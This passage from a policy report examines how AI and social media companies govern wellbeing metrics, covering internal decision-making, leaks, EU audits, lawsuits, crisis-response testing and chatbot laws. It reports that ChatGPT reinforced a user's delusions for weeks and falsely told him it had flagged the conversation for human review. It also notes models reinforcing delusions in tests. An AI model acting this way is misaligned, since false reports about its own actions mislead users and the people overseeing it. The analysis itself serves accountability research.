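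Flexibility is defensible because a student who already understands a problem may just want to check the answer, and one who can't get it from ChatGPT can open another chatbot. But in the phone-limit experiment people chose their own limits, whereas here a parent sets the hours and the teenager can cancel them immediately. Parents who don't know this will overestimate how much control they have.

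A hard lock might also send students to a competitor, so OpenAI has a commercial reason to avoid one. That reason may not have influenced the design, and OpenAI's explanation is plausible. OpenAI could test something weaker than a lock, such as a five-minute delay before a student can leave study mode or a notice to the parent when the student leaves. It would be capture if OpenAI found that the delay helped students learn but dropped it because they used ChatGPT less.

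## Who controls the metric inside the company

The people who run a wellbeing metric usually can't act on it alone. Other people set the product team's goals and bonuses, decide whether a launch goes ahead, fund the wellbeing team, and approve what the company publishes. So a company can measure users' reliance on its product accurately and do very little about it. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions is about Meta and OpenAI.

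### Goals and bonuses

The Code Orange memo gave OpenAI's staff a target for daily users, but the company has not announced a target for reducing emotional reliance. There may be no one at the company who has to explain a rise in reliance, as someone must when daily users fall short of the target.

AI companies disclose little about bonuses, but many of their employees own shares. Suppose a safety researcher holds $2 million of company stock, and a strong quarter for user growth raises its value by 5%. The researcher gains $100,000 even without a bonus tied to growth. Shares also give staff a reason to avoid scandals, though this protects users only from harms that are likely to become public.

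CNBC reported in February 2019 that Zuckerberg had told Facebook staff their bonuses would depend partly on progress with major social issues. The change seems to have had limited effect. A company-wide bonus gives one employee among 35,000 little reason to behave differently, and product teams kept their own metrics. More than a year later, Facebook was still unwilling to give up a material amount of meaningful social interactions (MSI) for a safer News Feed.

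In 2024, Microsoft tied a third of the individual performance part of top executives' bonuses to cybersecurity. A similar rule for wellbeing would be harder to write, because users' dependence can rise slowly without a definite event like a security breach.

Arturo Béjar argued for different goals as a consultant at Instagram from 2019 to 2021. He helped staff design a survey that asked users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that about one in eight respondents under 16 had received an unwanted sexual advance in those seven days.

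Meta's main public measure was prevalence, the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. In November 2021 the company estimated that 5 or 6 of every 10,000 views on Instagram were of bullying or harassment. Even at 5 in 10,000, a teenager who sees 1,000 posts and comments a week has about a 39% chance of seeing at least one example that week. Prevalence leaves out hurtful content that the rules allow.

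In October 2021 Béjar emailed the survey's findings to Zuckerberg, Mosseri and other executives, and urged them to set goals based on what users report. Two years later he told a Senate subcommittee that Zuckerberg had never replied and that the company had not acted on the warning. Meta spokesman Andy Stone answered that prevalence and surveys measure different things and that the company acts on both. They do measure different things, but Béjar was complaining about which of the two measures teams were required to improve.

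### Who can stop a launch

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has formal power to order changes to a model or halt its release, under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press that its concerns include the effect of AI models on people's mental health. He declined to say whether it had ever stopped a release, so outsiders can't tell whether it would stop one over emotional reliance.

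OpenAI has delayed at least one release over safety concerns, according to 600 WREC's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). However, the staff who thought the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt wrong could object to it but not block it.

Outside advisers have even less formal power. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group to advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. A later version of the page lists six members. David Bickham and Mathilde Cerioli study children and technology, while Munmun De Choudhury, Tracy Dennis-Tiwary and David Mohr work on technology and mental health. Robert Ross is a former pediatrician who ran a large health foundation. *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included* also named Andrew Przybylski, who studies human behaviour and technology,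 and criticised the lack of a suicide prevention expert.

The council has had some influence on details. OpenAI says that individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first, and that their comments made its messages to families more caring. But the company also wrote, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." The council is advisory, so OpenAI can release a feature even if the council warns that it is dangerous.

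The planned erotica mode tested this arrangement. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026 and that its members unanimously objected. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. OpenAI did not drop the plan at that point.

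OpenAI indefinitely shelved its erotic ChatGPT feature in March. It had announced the feature confidently and then delayed it twice, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026) reports that a spokesperson described it as "on hold". Employees and investors raised emotional dependence among their concerns, so this is the best public example of wellbeing affecting a launch at OpenAI.

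The council's influence is harder to judge. Investors have a power over OpenAI that psychologists don't, and the company was cutting other projects that week, including its Sora video app. The council's objection had reached the press while the feature was still planned, which made a launch more embarrassing. If nobody had leaked the objection, OpenAI could have launched the feature without the public knowing that the company's own advisers opposed it.

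Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who opposed the feature, had already lost her job (da Costa, *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt*). According to KFGO's summary of the Journal's reporting, OpenAI said it had fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, and she called the accusation "absolutely false". The dispute bears directly on wellbeing because she had objected to a feature that might make people dependent, but the public evidence can't establish why OpenAI dismissed her. The company's later retreat suggests that her objection had merit, though it isn't evidence about the accusation.

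Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apparently made a key decision about AI companions himself, as he did about cosmetic surgery filters. Reuters reported in January 2026 on internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general had filed in court. Staff had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, and one employee wrote that leaders of the AI group had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta said the attorney general had chosen documents selectively.

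Giving more people a veto doesn't guarantee that they will block a harmful policy. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved a rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, called those passages mistaken and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

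Anthropic announced in 2023 that a trust, whose members hold no shares in the company, would gain the power to elect a majority of its board. This unusual check on management could protect users if growth and wellbeing came into serious conflict, but a trust that chooses directors is unlikely to review small rises in user dependence before each model release.

### Who pays for the work

Facebook once had a team that studied and tried to reduce problematic use. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that about one in eight users in the company's surveys described compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. Facebook adopted some of the team's proposed fixes, including optional features that encouraged breaks. It closed the team in late 2019.

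Facebook told the Journal that it had built tools to help people manage their use and had recently begun a new effort on the problem. It also objected that problematic use is not the same as addiction. When a company closes a team, other teams may take over its work, but they have other goals and may not notice if the share of affected users rises from one in eight to one in seven.

The one-in-eight figure depends heavily on the definition. In 2019 three Facebook researchers, Justin Cheng, Moira Burke and Elena Goetz Davis, published a survey of 20,000 American users and estimated that at most 3.1% had problematic use, which they defined as both harm to a person's life and difficulty controlling use. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't prove that Facebook was hiding anything, although the company published the lower one and the public learned of the higher one from leaked documents.

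Money remained a problem after the team closed. In August 2021 Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, asked Zuckerberg for more staff to work on wellbeing, according to emails that US senators released in 2024. The company refused. Zuckerberg told the Senate that Meta had about 40,000 people working on safety and security, but that total doesn't show how many of them worked on compulsive use.

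OpenAI's researchers had difficulty getting even a simple feature adopted. After their study with MIT, they suggested that ChatGPT encourage people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The suggestion made no progress for months, until reports emerged of severe harm to some users. The doubts about the study were reasonable, but OpenAI could easily have run an A/B test of the reminder.

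OpenAI has since put more resources into this work. Its *Helping people when they need it most* mentions more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries, and by October 2025 more than 170 clinicians had contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety systems, gave a presentation in June 2025 about protecting vulnerable users. Colleagues later approached him at lunch to say how much the work mattered, and some offered to help. Support for a wellbeing metric can therefore come from well outside the wellbeing team.

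Several of the people in charge have left, however. Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on emotional over-reliance, was leaving by late 2025, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT's Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. The Verge reported in January 2026 that she had joined Anthropic. The Financial Times' *OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* reports that Heidecke and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left later that year. None of these departures shows that OpenAI cut the work. Still, a company needs someone who remembers why the definition of a wellbeing metric changed and is senior enough to object when a team ignores the metric.

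OpenAI also moved the Model Behavior team. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that its roughly 14 members would join the larger group responsible for the later stages of training. This might give them more influence over how models behave, or make it harder for them to criticise a model their own group trained.

### The people who read the conversations

An automatic detector can flag far more conversations than people can read. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing ones. OpenAI says that when it detects users who are planning to harm others, a "small team" reviews their conversations and can ban their accounts.

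OpenAI's October 2025 estimates imply that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each person and read for 35 hours a week could cover 420 people. Ten reviewers would cover about 0.35% of the total, and covering everyone would take around 2,900 reviewers.

At $100,000 each, those reviewers would cost about $290 million a year, less than 1% of OpenAI's projected revenue for 2026. The company could afford this, but many people would be horrified to learn that a stranger had read their most private conversation, and might stop telling ChatGPT anything. It may be better for human reviewers to check random samples and the most urgent cases. Even then, how many cases count as urgent would depend on the size of the team.

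Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found another weak point in more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT spent nearly a month convincing Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report the problem, it falsely said that it had marked the conversation for human review.

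Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him. He asked for someone in safety or legal to look at his case and received another generic message, about checking the chatbot's answers. Adler concedes that support staff handle an enormous number of messages and that many aren't equipped to help people in crisis. But Brooks had explicitly described psychological harm and offered to send the evidence. OpenAI could have found this case without a classifier if support staff had a way to pass it on.

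### Who decides what gets published

The most serious allegation about publication comes from school districts suing Meta. Their filings say that in a 2020 Meta study called Project Mercury, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, and that Meta then ended the research and blamed the results on negative media coverage. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, since people who believed Facebook was bad for them would expect to feel better without it.

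Participants' expectations are a problem in such studies, including Zhao and colleagues' experiment with AI assistants. But researchers can reduce the problem by asking everyone to take a break and varying its length. Academics and Meta researchers did this before the 2020 US election, comparing people who left Facebook for six weeks with people who left for one week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and the researchers published the result in 2025.

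Meta had agreed in advance that it could not veto that project's findings, but it controlled Project Mercury. Comparing the two gives better evidence about control over publication than either study alone, although the Mercury work may have had faults that don't appear in the filings.

OpenAI's internal document on life advice became public in November 2026 because an employee gave it to The New York Times. According to Faisal's account of the story, nearly half of the conversations seeking life advice, or about 7% of all ChatGPT conversations, concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. OpenAI had published a much smaller figure for relationships and personal reflection, 1.9% of messages, but it used different categories.

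The document also included a warning from OpenAI's model behavior team, which had reviewed ChatGPT's relationship advice. The team warned that ChatGPT could escalate a user's emotions, begin analysing a situation before it had enough context, or give definite answers to questions that nobody can answer, such as "Will he love me again?" These wellbeing problems would be easy to miss in a count of attached users, because someone can get bad advice about a partner without being attached to ChatGPT.

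OpenAI had published neither the 15% figure nor the team's warning. Without the employee, users would not have known that OpenAI's staff doubted the advice they were getting. The company told the Times that it was working with mental health experts on a test of how new versions handle difficult relationship questions, but gave no date for the test. It may have wanted to finish the test before publishing anything, and a wellbeing team is supposed to raise this kind of criticism internally.

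OpenAI has published other results that went against its interests, including its study with MIT and its estimates of suicidal intent and emotional attachment. It released those estimates alongside news of an improved model, which made them easier to publish than a problem it had not yet fixed. Anthropic reported a rise in potentially disempowering conversations without a similar improvement to announce.

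Reports about OpenAI's economic research raise a similar concern. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the economist Tom Cunningham had left after warning colleagues that the team was under pressure to advocate for the company. Gizmodo's *OpenAI accused of self-censoring research that paints AI in a bad light* adds that the team's head, Aaron Chatterji, reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, whose background is in political damage control. The team found that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji.

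This dispute is mainly about jobs and productivity, so it is only indirect evidence about wellbeing. But the 1.9% figure came from a paper that Chatterji and Cunningham wrote with others, including Zoë Hitzig, who later resigned over advertising. Nothing suggests that the figure is wrong, but a global affairs department has an interest in which figures the public sees. A wellbeing team that reported to it would face the same pressure.

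In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, left after managers told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Google said that the paper fell short of its standards and that it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. Reuters reported that month that Google had asked some researchers to strike a positive tone in papers on sensitive topics. The same kind of review could delay a study of dependence on assistants, though that was not the subject of Gebru's paper.

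### How OpenAI treats dissent

In early October 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

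The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. OpenAI needs to protect some information, and a person can break a confidentiality rule while raising a valid safety concern. Outsiders can't decide who is right without the messages and the rules that applied to them.

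David Robinson resigned at about the same time. He says he led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, which include its emotional reliance scores. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays his argument that releasing products and then repairing them "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as AI becomes more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Robinson's description fits the company's handling of reliance scores, though his own example was of OpenAI's AI breaching another company's systems.

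Neither the dismissals nor Robinson's resignation directly concerned wellbeing, but they may affect what the people who monitor reliance at the same company think is safe to say. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications had discouraged open disagreement. An employee did still share the life-advice document with the Times, whose article appeared nearly two months after the first reports of the dismissals, but someone willing to share a document secretly may not feel free to object in a meeting.

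Some of the reported conflict is also unclear. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes the company's denial. Even if the report is right, the closure of a catastrophic-risk team is a poor indicator of the resources for work on emotional reliance, because the two can compete for the same staff and attention.

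### The companies that leak most

OpenAI and Meta look worse than their competitors partly because outsiders know more about them. Dozens of OpenAI employees have talked to reporters, and lawsuits have forced Meta to hand over a huge number of documents. There is no comparable public record for Anthropic or Google's Gemini team. Their wellbeing staff may have more influence, or they may lose the same arguments without the public learning of it.

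Suppose two companies each overrule their wellbeing team ten times a year. At one, each decision has a 30% chance of reaching the press, and at the other 3%. Over three years, the first would have about nine public scandals and the second about one, even though they treated their users equally badly. Counting scandals would mostly measure how willing employees are to talk and how many lawsuits each company faces.

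A company can also reduce its chance of being exposed by leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's security team gives news articles about the company to a version of ChatGPT with access to staff Slack messages and email, which then suggests who could have seen the leaked information. Companies have good reasons to catch people who leak trade secrets, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. But if employees become afraid to share documents like the one on life advice, OpenAI's public record on wellbeing could improve without any change in how it treats its users.

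## What outside tests and legal audits have checked

Leaks depend on employees who are willing to risk their jobs, so some governments now require more regular checks. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to pay for a yearly audit and share some of their data with researchers. AI assistants have faced fewer legal checks, but independent groups have tested how they respond to people in crisis. To tell whether engagement incentives have captured a company's wellbeing metric, an outsider would need to know how the company defines the metric, how the results have changed, and what happened when a launch made them worse. Hardly any of these checks have provided that information.

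### What DSA auditors concluded about wellbeing

The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 34, these companies must assess the risks of their services every year, including serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, and Article 37 requires an independent auditor to check that they comply. The company chooses and pays the auditor but must hand over all relevant data, including data about its algorithms.

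Auditors made little use of this access in their first reports, published in late 2024. Holznagel (2025) notes in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that the accounting firm EY gave no conclusion on whether Facebook had properly assessed and reduced its risks, protected minors or avoided manipulative design. KPMG left the first two questions open for TikTok too. Both firms reasoned that the European Commission was already investigating and might find evidence that contradicted them. Holznagel finds nothing in the law that allows these gaps, and they are in the areas where an audit would be most useful. X was under a similar investigation, but the consulting firm FTI audited the company anyway and reported seeing no evidence of robust risk assessments.

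When auditors did examine risk assessments, they mostly checked the procedure. At YouTube, EY inspected the criteria and thresholds for scoring each risk, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY ever questioned them. EY also declined to give an opinion on the design of YouTube's algorithms. Under its agreement with Meta, EY could not give opinions on how to interpret the law, so it relied on Meta's own definitions of vague terms. An auditor working this way could confirm that an AI company has a reliance score and a launch threshold without checking whether the threshold is too lenient.

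*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to methods that auditors borrowed from finance. Those methods check whether a company's controls exist and work at one moment, which suits financial records better than an algorithm that responds to each user. The paper cites research on accounts that had never commented on TikTok. For 34% of the videos these accounts saw, TikTok's explanation was "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who trusted such explanations would be relying on false information. The paper recommends that auditors simulate users and record what the algorithm shows them. It studied rules on advertising, minors and transparency, but the same criticism applies to an audit of wellbeing.

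Reported results improved in the second round of audits. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. KPMG is itself a DSA auditor, so it has some interest in the system's reputation. The audit opinions on the rules closest to wellbeing are listed below.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
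| Assess risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 50% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |

Auditors gave only one platform a negative opinion on manipulative design, because of its infinite scroll and time-limited offers. In many of their comments, they asked for better documentation. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditor again cited the Commission's investigations and gave no overall opinion.

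Across all duties, positive opinions rose from 72% to 79%. Some of that rise may reflect real improvement, but a company can also earn a better opinion by documenting what it already does. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* found that the first assessments and audits were vague about their data and metrics and paid too little attention to platform design. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) notes that the latest documents still don't establish whether companies keep users safe. Google did, however, add unhealthy relationships with chatbots to its list of risks this year.

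### The Commission's cases on addictive design

The European Commission has drawn firmer conclusions than the auditors. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, and in July it reached the same view of Facebook and Instagram. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) describes an investigation that drew on Meta's internal data and documents as well as outside research. The Commission concluded that Meta had disregarded available information about how long minors use its apps at night. It also concluded that Meta's time-management tools, including those on by default for teenagers, are easy to dismiss and don't meaningfully reduce use.

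In November the Commission turned to TikTok's "For You" feed, which can keep showing videos about sadness or body image to people who have watched similar ones. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments, but the Commission said the company had not analysed them properly or introduced adequate safeguards. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, points to two Amnesty International studies, the first from 2023, of how the feed draws in children who engage with videos about mental health.

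These findings were all preliminary when the Commission announced them, and the companies can contest them. TikTok called the February finding "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis of the Meta case is contestable. If the Commission wins, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, which would be about $12 billion for Meta based on its 2025 revenue. The binding commitments the Commission obtained from Meta in December cover reporting tools and appeals against moderation decisions (Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 2026), but not the design of the feed.

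The clearest change to an engagement feature came in 2024, before any auditor had reported. TikTok had released TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points for tasks such as watching videos. Article 34 of the DSA requires a company to assess the risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them, and the Commission said TikTok had not done so. TikTok suspended the rewards within days of the Commission opening a case, and later made a binding promise to keep them out of the EU. The DSA can influence a launch, but in this case the Commission had to notice the feature and act quickly.

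### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers, paid by their own funders, request internal data to study risks to the public. The Commission's 2025 rules for these requests include A/B test results as an example of such data. In principle, university researchers could now request the results of an experiment like Instagram's test of hidden like counts, which the public learned about in detail only from leaked documents. But they would first need to know or guess that the experiment existed, and the company can object that disclosure would expose trade secrets.

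Public data has also become harder to access. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle the following year. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will be able to check whether the default time limits in Meta's US settlement work. The worry is reasonable, since only a lawsuit revealed how little TikTok's time limit did.

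The European Commission found a breach at X that no auditor had reported, even though researchers had complained publicly for years. KPMG's review found no negative audit opinion on researchers' access at any platform in the second round. But in December 2025 the Commission fined X partly for breaching its duty to give researchers access, and in July 2026 it accepted the company's plan to comply, according to *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design* (Chapman, 2026). X has six months to carry out the plan (*Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE*, Executive Digest, 2026).

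### Why lawsuits have revealed more

Lawsuits have produced much more specific evidence about launch decisions than DSA audits have, although auditors have a legal right to much of the same data. Auditors ask whether a company has a suitable process and follows it. Plaintiffs usually need to show that the company knew about a harm and failed to act, so they ask for emails, experiment results and proposals that executives rejected. They can question staff under oath, and a judge can punish a company for hiding documents. A plaintiff's lawyer also gains by finding something damaging, while an auditor who does so may lose a client.

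Courts also disclose more of what they collect. The Commission had Meta's internal data when it criticised the company's time-management tools, but its announcement contains no figure for how much the tools reduced use. The Kentucky complaint against TikTok contained such a figure, which became public only because of a faulty redaction. Under the DSA, the accused company can read the Commission's file, but the public can't.

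Court disclosure is still a poor substitute for regular checks. It comes years after the launch, covers only companies that somebody has sued, and often shows the public only the passages lawyers chose to quote. A settlement can stop it altogether, as it did in Meta's Oakland trial. Court disclosure may also discourage research, because executives have a reason not to commission a study of compulsive use if it is likely to become evidence against the company. A duty to measure harm would help, because a company could no longer protect itself by not studying the harm.

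AI companies now face the same process. Families have sued OpenAI over deaths and mental health crises, and their lawyers can ask how the company weighed users' reliance on ChatGPT against growth. In a separate copyright case, a federal court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations. Courts can evidently obtain users' conversations, though many users would be unhappy to learn that lawyers may read theirs.

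### Transluce's test of chatbots in a crisis

The largest outside test of assistants came from Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, in August 2026. Its researchers created 157 simulated users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them difficult cases. They tested 77 variants of models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta in more than 50,000 conversations with these users. Transluce used automated judges to check the conversations for 14 behaviours it had defined with the help of more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

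The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for some earlier models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. The newer models almost never endorsed or assisted suicide, and they encouraged people to seek human support more often than the earlier ones did. These results are good evidence that models have improved at handling an obvious crisis, but the percentages don't describe ordinary use because Transluce chose hard cases.

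The remaining failures tended to occur when a user presented a crisis as a practical task. A model might help with a story about suicide or a farewell note to relatives, even when the details suggested the user was in danger. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study* (2026).

Most outside testers reach a company's models through its API, the connection for developers. Ordinary people use an app, which can add the company's own instructions and safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could compare the two. Apart from banners offering crisis resources, the models were not generally safer in the apps. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss a bad API result by saying its app would have caught the problem. The comparison doesn't cover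 older models, which are no longer available in the apps, so the improvement users experienced may have been larger or smaller than the API results suggest.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce anonymised information about how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce used it to make its simulated users more realistic and to check its methods, and published a dataset based on it. Few outsiders get this kind of help. The Youth AI Safety Institute, for example, had only ordinary accounts. But the companies helped Transluce voluntarily, so a company that dislikes the results can refuse next time.

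Transluce published its transcripts, its scoring rules, and a template of its agreements with the three companies, so readers can judge its independence. Mpathic runs a similar test in which trained psychologists hold long conversations with chatbots, but it has a more obvious conflict of interest. It is a for-profit business that leading AI companies pay for advice, as Axios reported in *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). That doesn't make its results wrong, and a firm that advises AI companies may know better than most where their models fail.

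Such tests can also go out of date quickly. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. Transluce tested models already in use, so its results could influence later releases but not the release of the models it tested.

Transluce's evaluation measures how models respond to a crisis, not whether users come to rely on them over the long term. Its conversations averaged about 20 messages, ten from each side, and its simulated users have no friendships that could weaken over the following months. A model could score perfectly on all 14 behaviours even if lonely users stopped talking to anyone else. The good results therefore support OpenAI's claim to have made ChatGPT safer for people in acute distress, but they give outsiders almost no evidence about whether the company's emotional reliance metric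 works.

### Laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have focused on the same emergencies. The table shows how far each current legal measure applies to a company's wellbeing metrics and to the experiments that inform its launches.

| Measure | Wellbeing metrics | Launch experiments |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Suicidal thoughts only | Only through lawsuits |
| New York's companion law | No | No |
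| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Yes, confidentially | Tests for harm, confidentially |
| EU Digital Services Act, for ChatGPT | Probably | On request |
| EU AI Act | Not directly | Not directly |
| UK Online Safety Act | Not for reliance | Not for reliance |
| White House accord | Undecided | Undecided |

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs, which probably includes ChatGPT as well as companion apps. Operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. According to OpenAI's figures, few teenagers use ChatGPT for three hours at a stretch, so teenagers would rarely see a reminder if OpenAI sent only those the law requires.

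From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Like OpenAI's data on referrals, this number won't measure how many people needed a referral and didn't get one. The law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but it has no equivalent for dependence. An early draft would have required regular outside audits and made operators take steps against unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed both provisions, the parts most relevant to capture. The law does let people harmed by a violation sue, so internal experiments may still become public through lawsuits.

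New York's law, in force since November 2025, protects users of all ages. Companion chatbots must refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and must regularly remind people that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law doesn't require companies to measure reliance or publish any results, so a company could comply even if its users were becoming more dependent.

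The Federal Trade Commission asked better questions in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Character.AI's developer, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after launch. Comparing a company's two answers could show whether its wellbeing metric has any influence. But the agency is using a power meant for research and must keep trade secrets confidential. Its similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years to produce a public report, and many of the products had changed by then.

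### European and British rules for assistants

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*). The category is an odd choice, but the DSA has none for large AI services, and ChatGPT can search the web (Bruns (2026), *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*). OpenAI's duties begin four months after the Commission notified it, so its first risk assessment is due around now and its first audit report is unlikely before late 2027.

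This could become the most powerful outside check on an assistant's wellbeing metrics. OpenAI will have to assess serious harm to mental wellbeing, pay an auditor to examine its work, and, if the Commission asks, explain how it tests its algorithms. It must also assess risky new features before launch, under the rule used against TikTok Lite. But the search engine label leaves out the DSA's ban on manipulative design and its specific duty to protect minors, which apply to online platforms. OpenAI might also argue that a conversation about loneliness isn't a search and falls outside the rules.

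The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. A regulator could try to use the ban against a chatbot that made people feel guilty for leaving, but the Act doesn't require a company to track how dependent its users are. Britain's Online Safety Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That change would apply to content that encourages suicide, which is illegal in Britain, but it would do little about reliance, because it is legal for a chatbot to be someone's only companion.

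OpenAI also plans to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, but Constantin reports that it will be about violence prevention, so it won't fill this gap either.

### The White House accord's auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The commitment is voluntary and puts into practice an accord the companies signed with President Trump in September.

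Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors, so it is too early to know whether anyone will examine reliance scores or the A/B tests behind a launch. The companies will choose their own auditors, as platforms do under the DSA, and "internal controls" is a term from financial auditing. If the standards require only that a company has a launch procedure and follows it, OpenAI could have passed with GPT-5.1 Instant despite the fall in its emotional reliance score. To judge the launch decision itself, an auditor would have to ask how large a fall would have stopped the launch, and OpenAI would need to have written down an answer beforehand.

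## Audit designs that make a metric harder to game

When companies choose and pay their own auditors, as platforms do under the DSA, an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who picked and paid the auditors and then measured pollution independently.

### The Gujarat experiment

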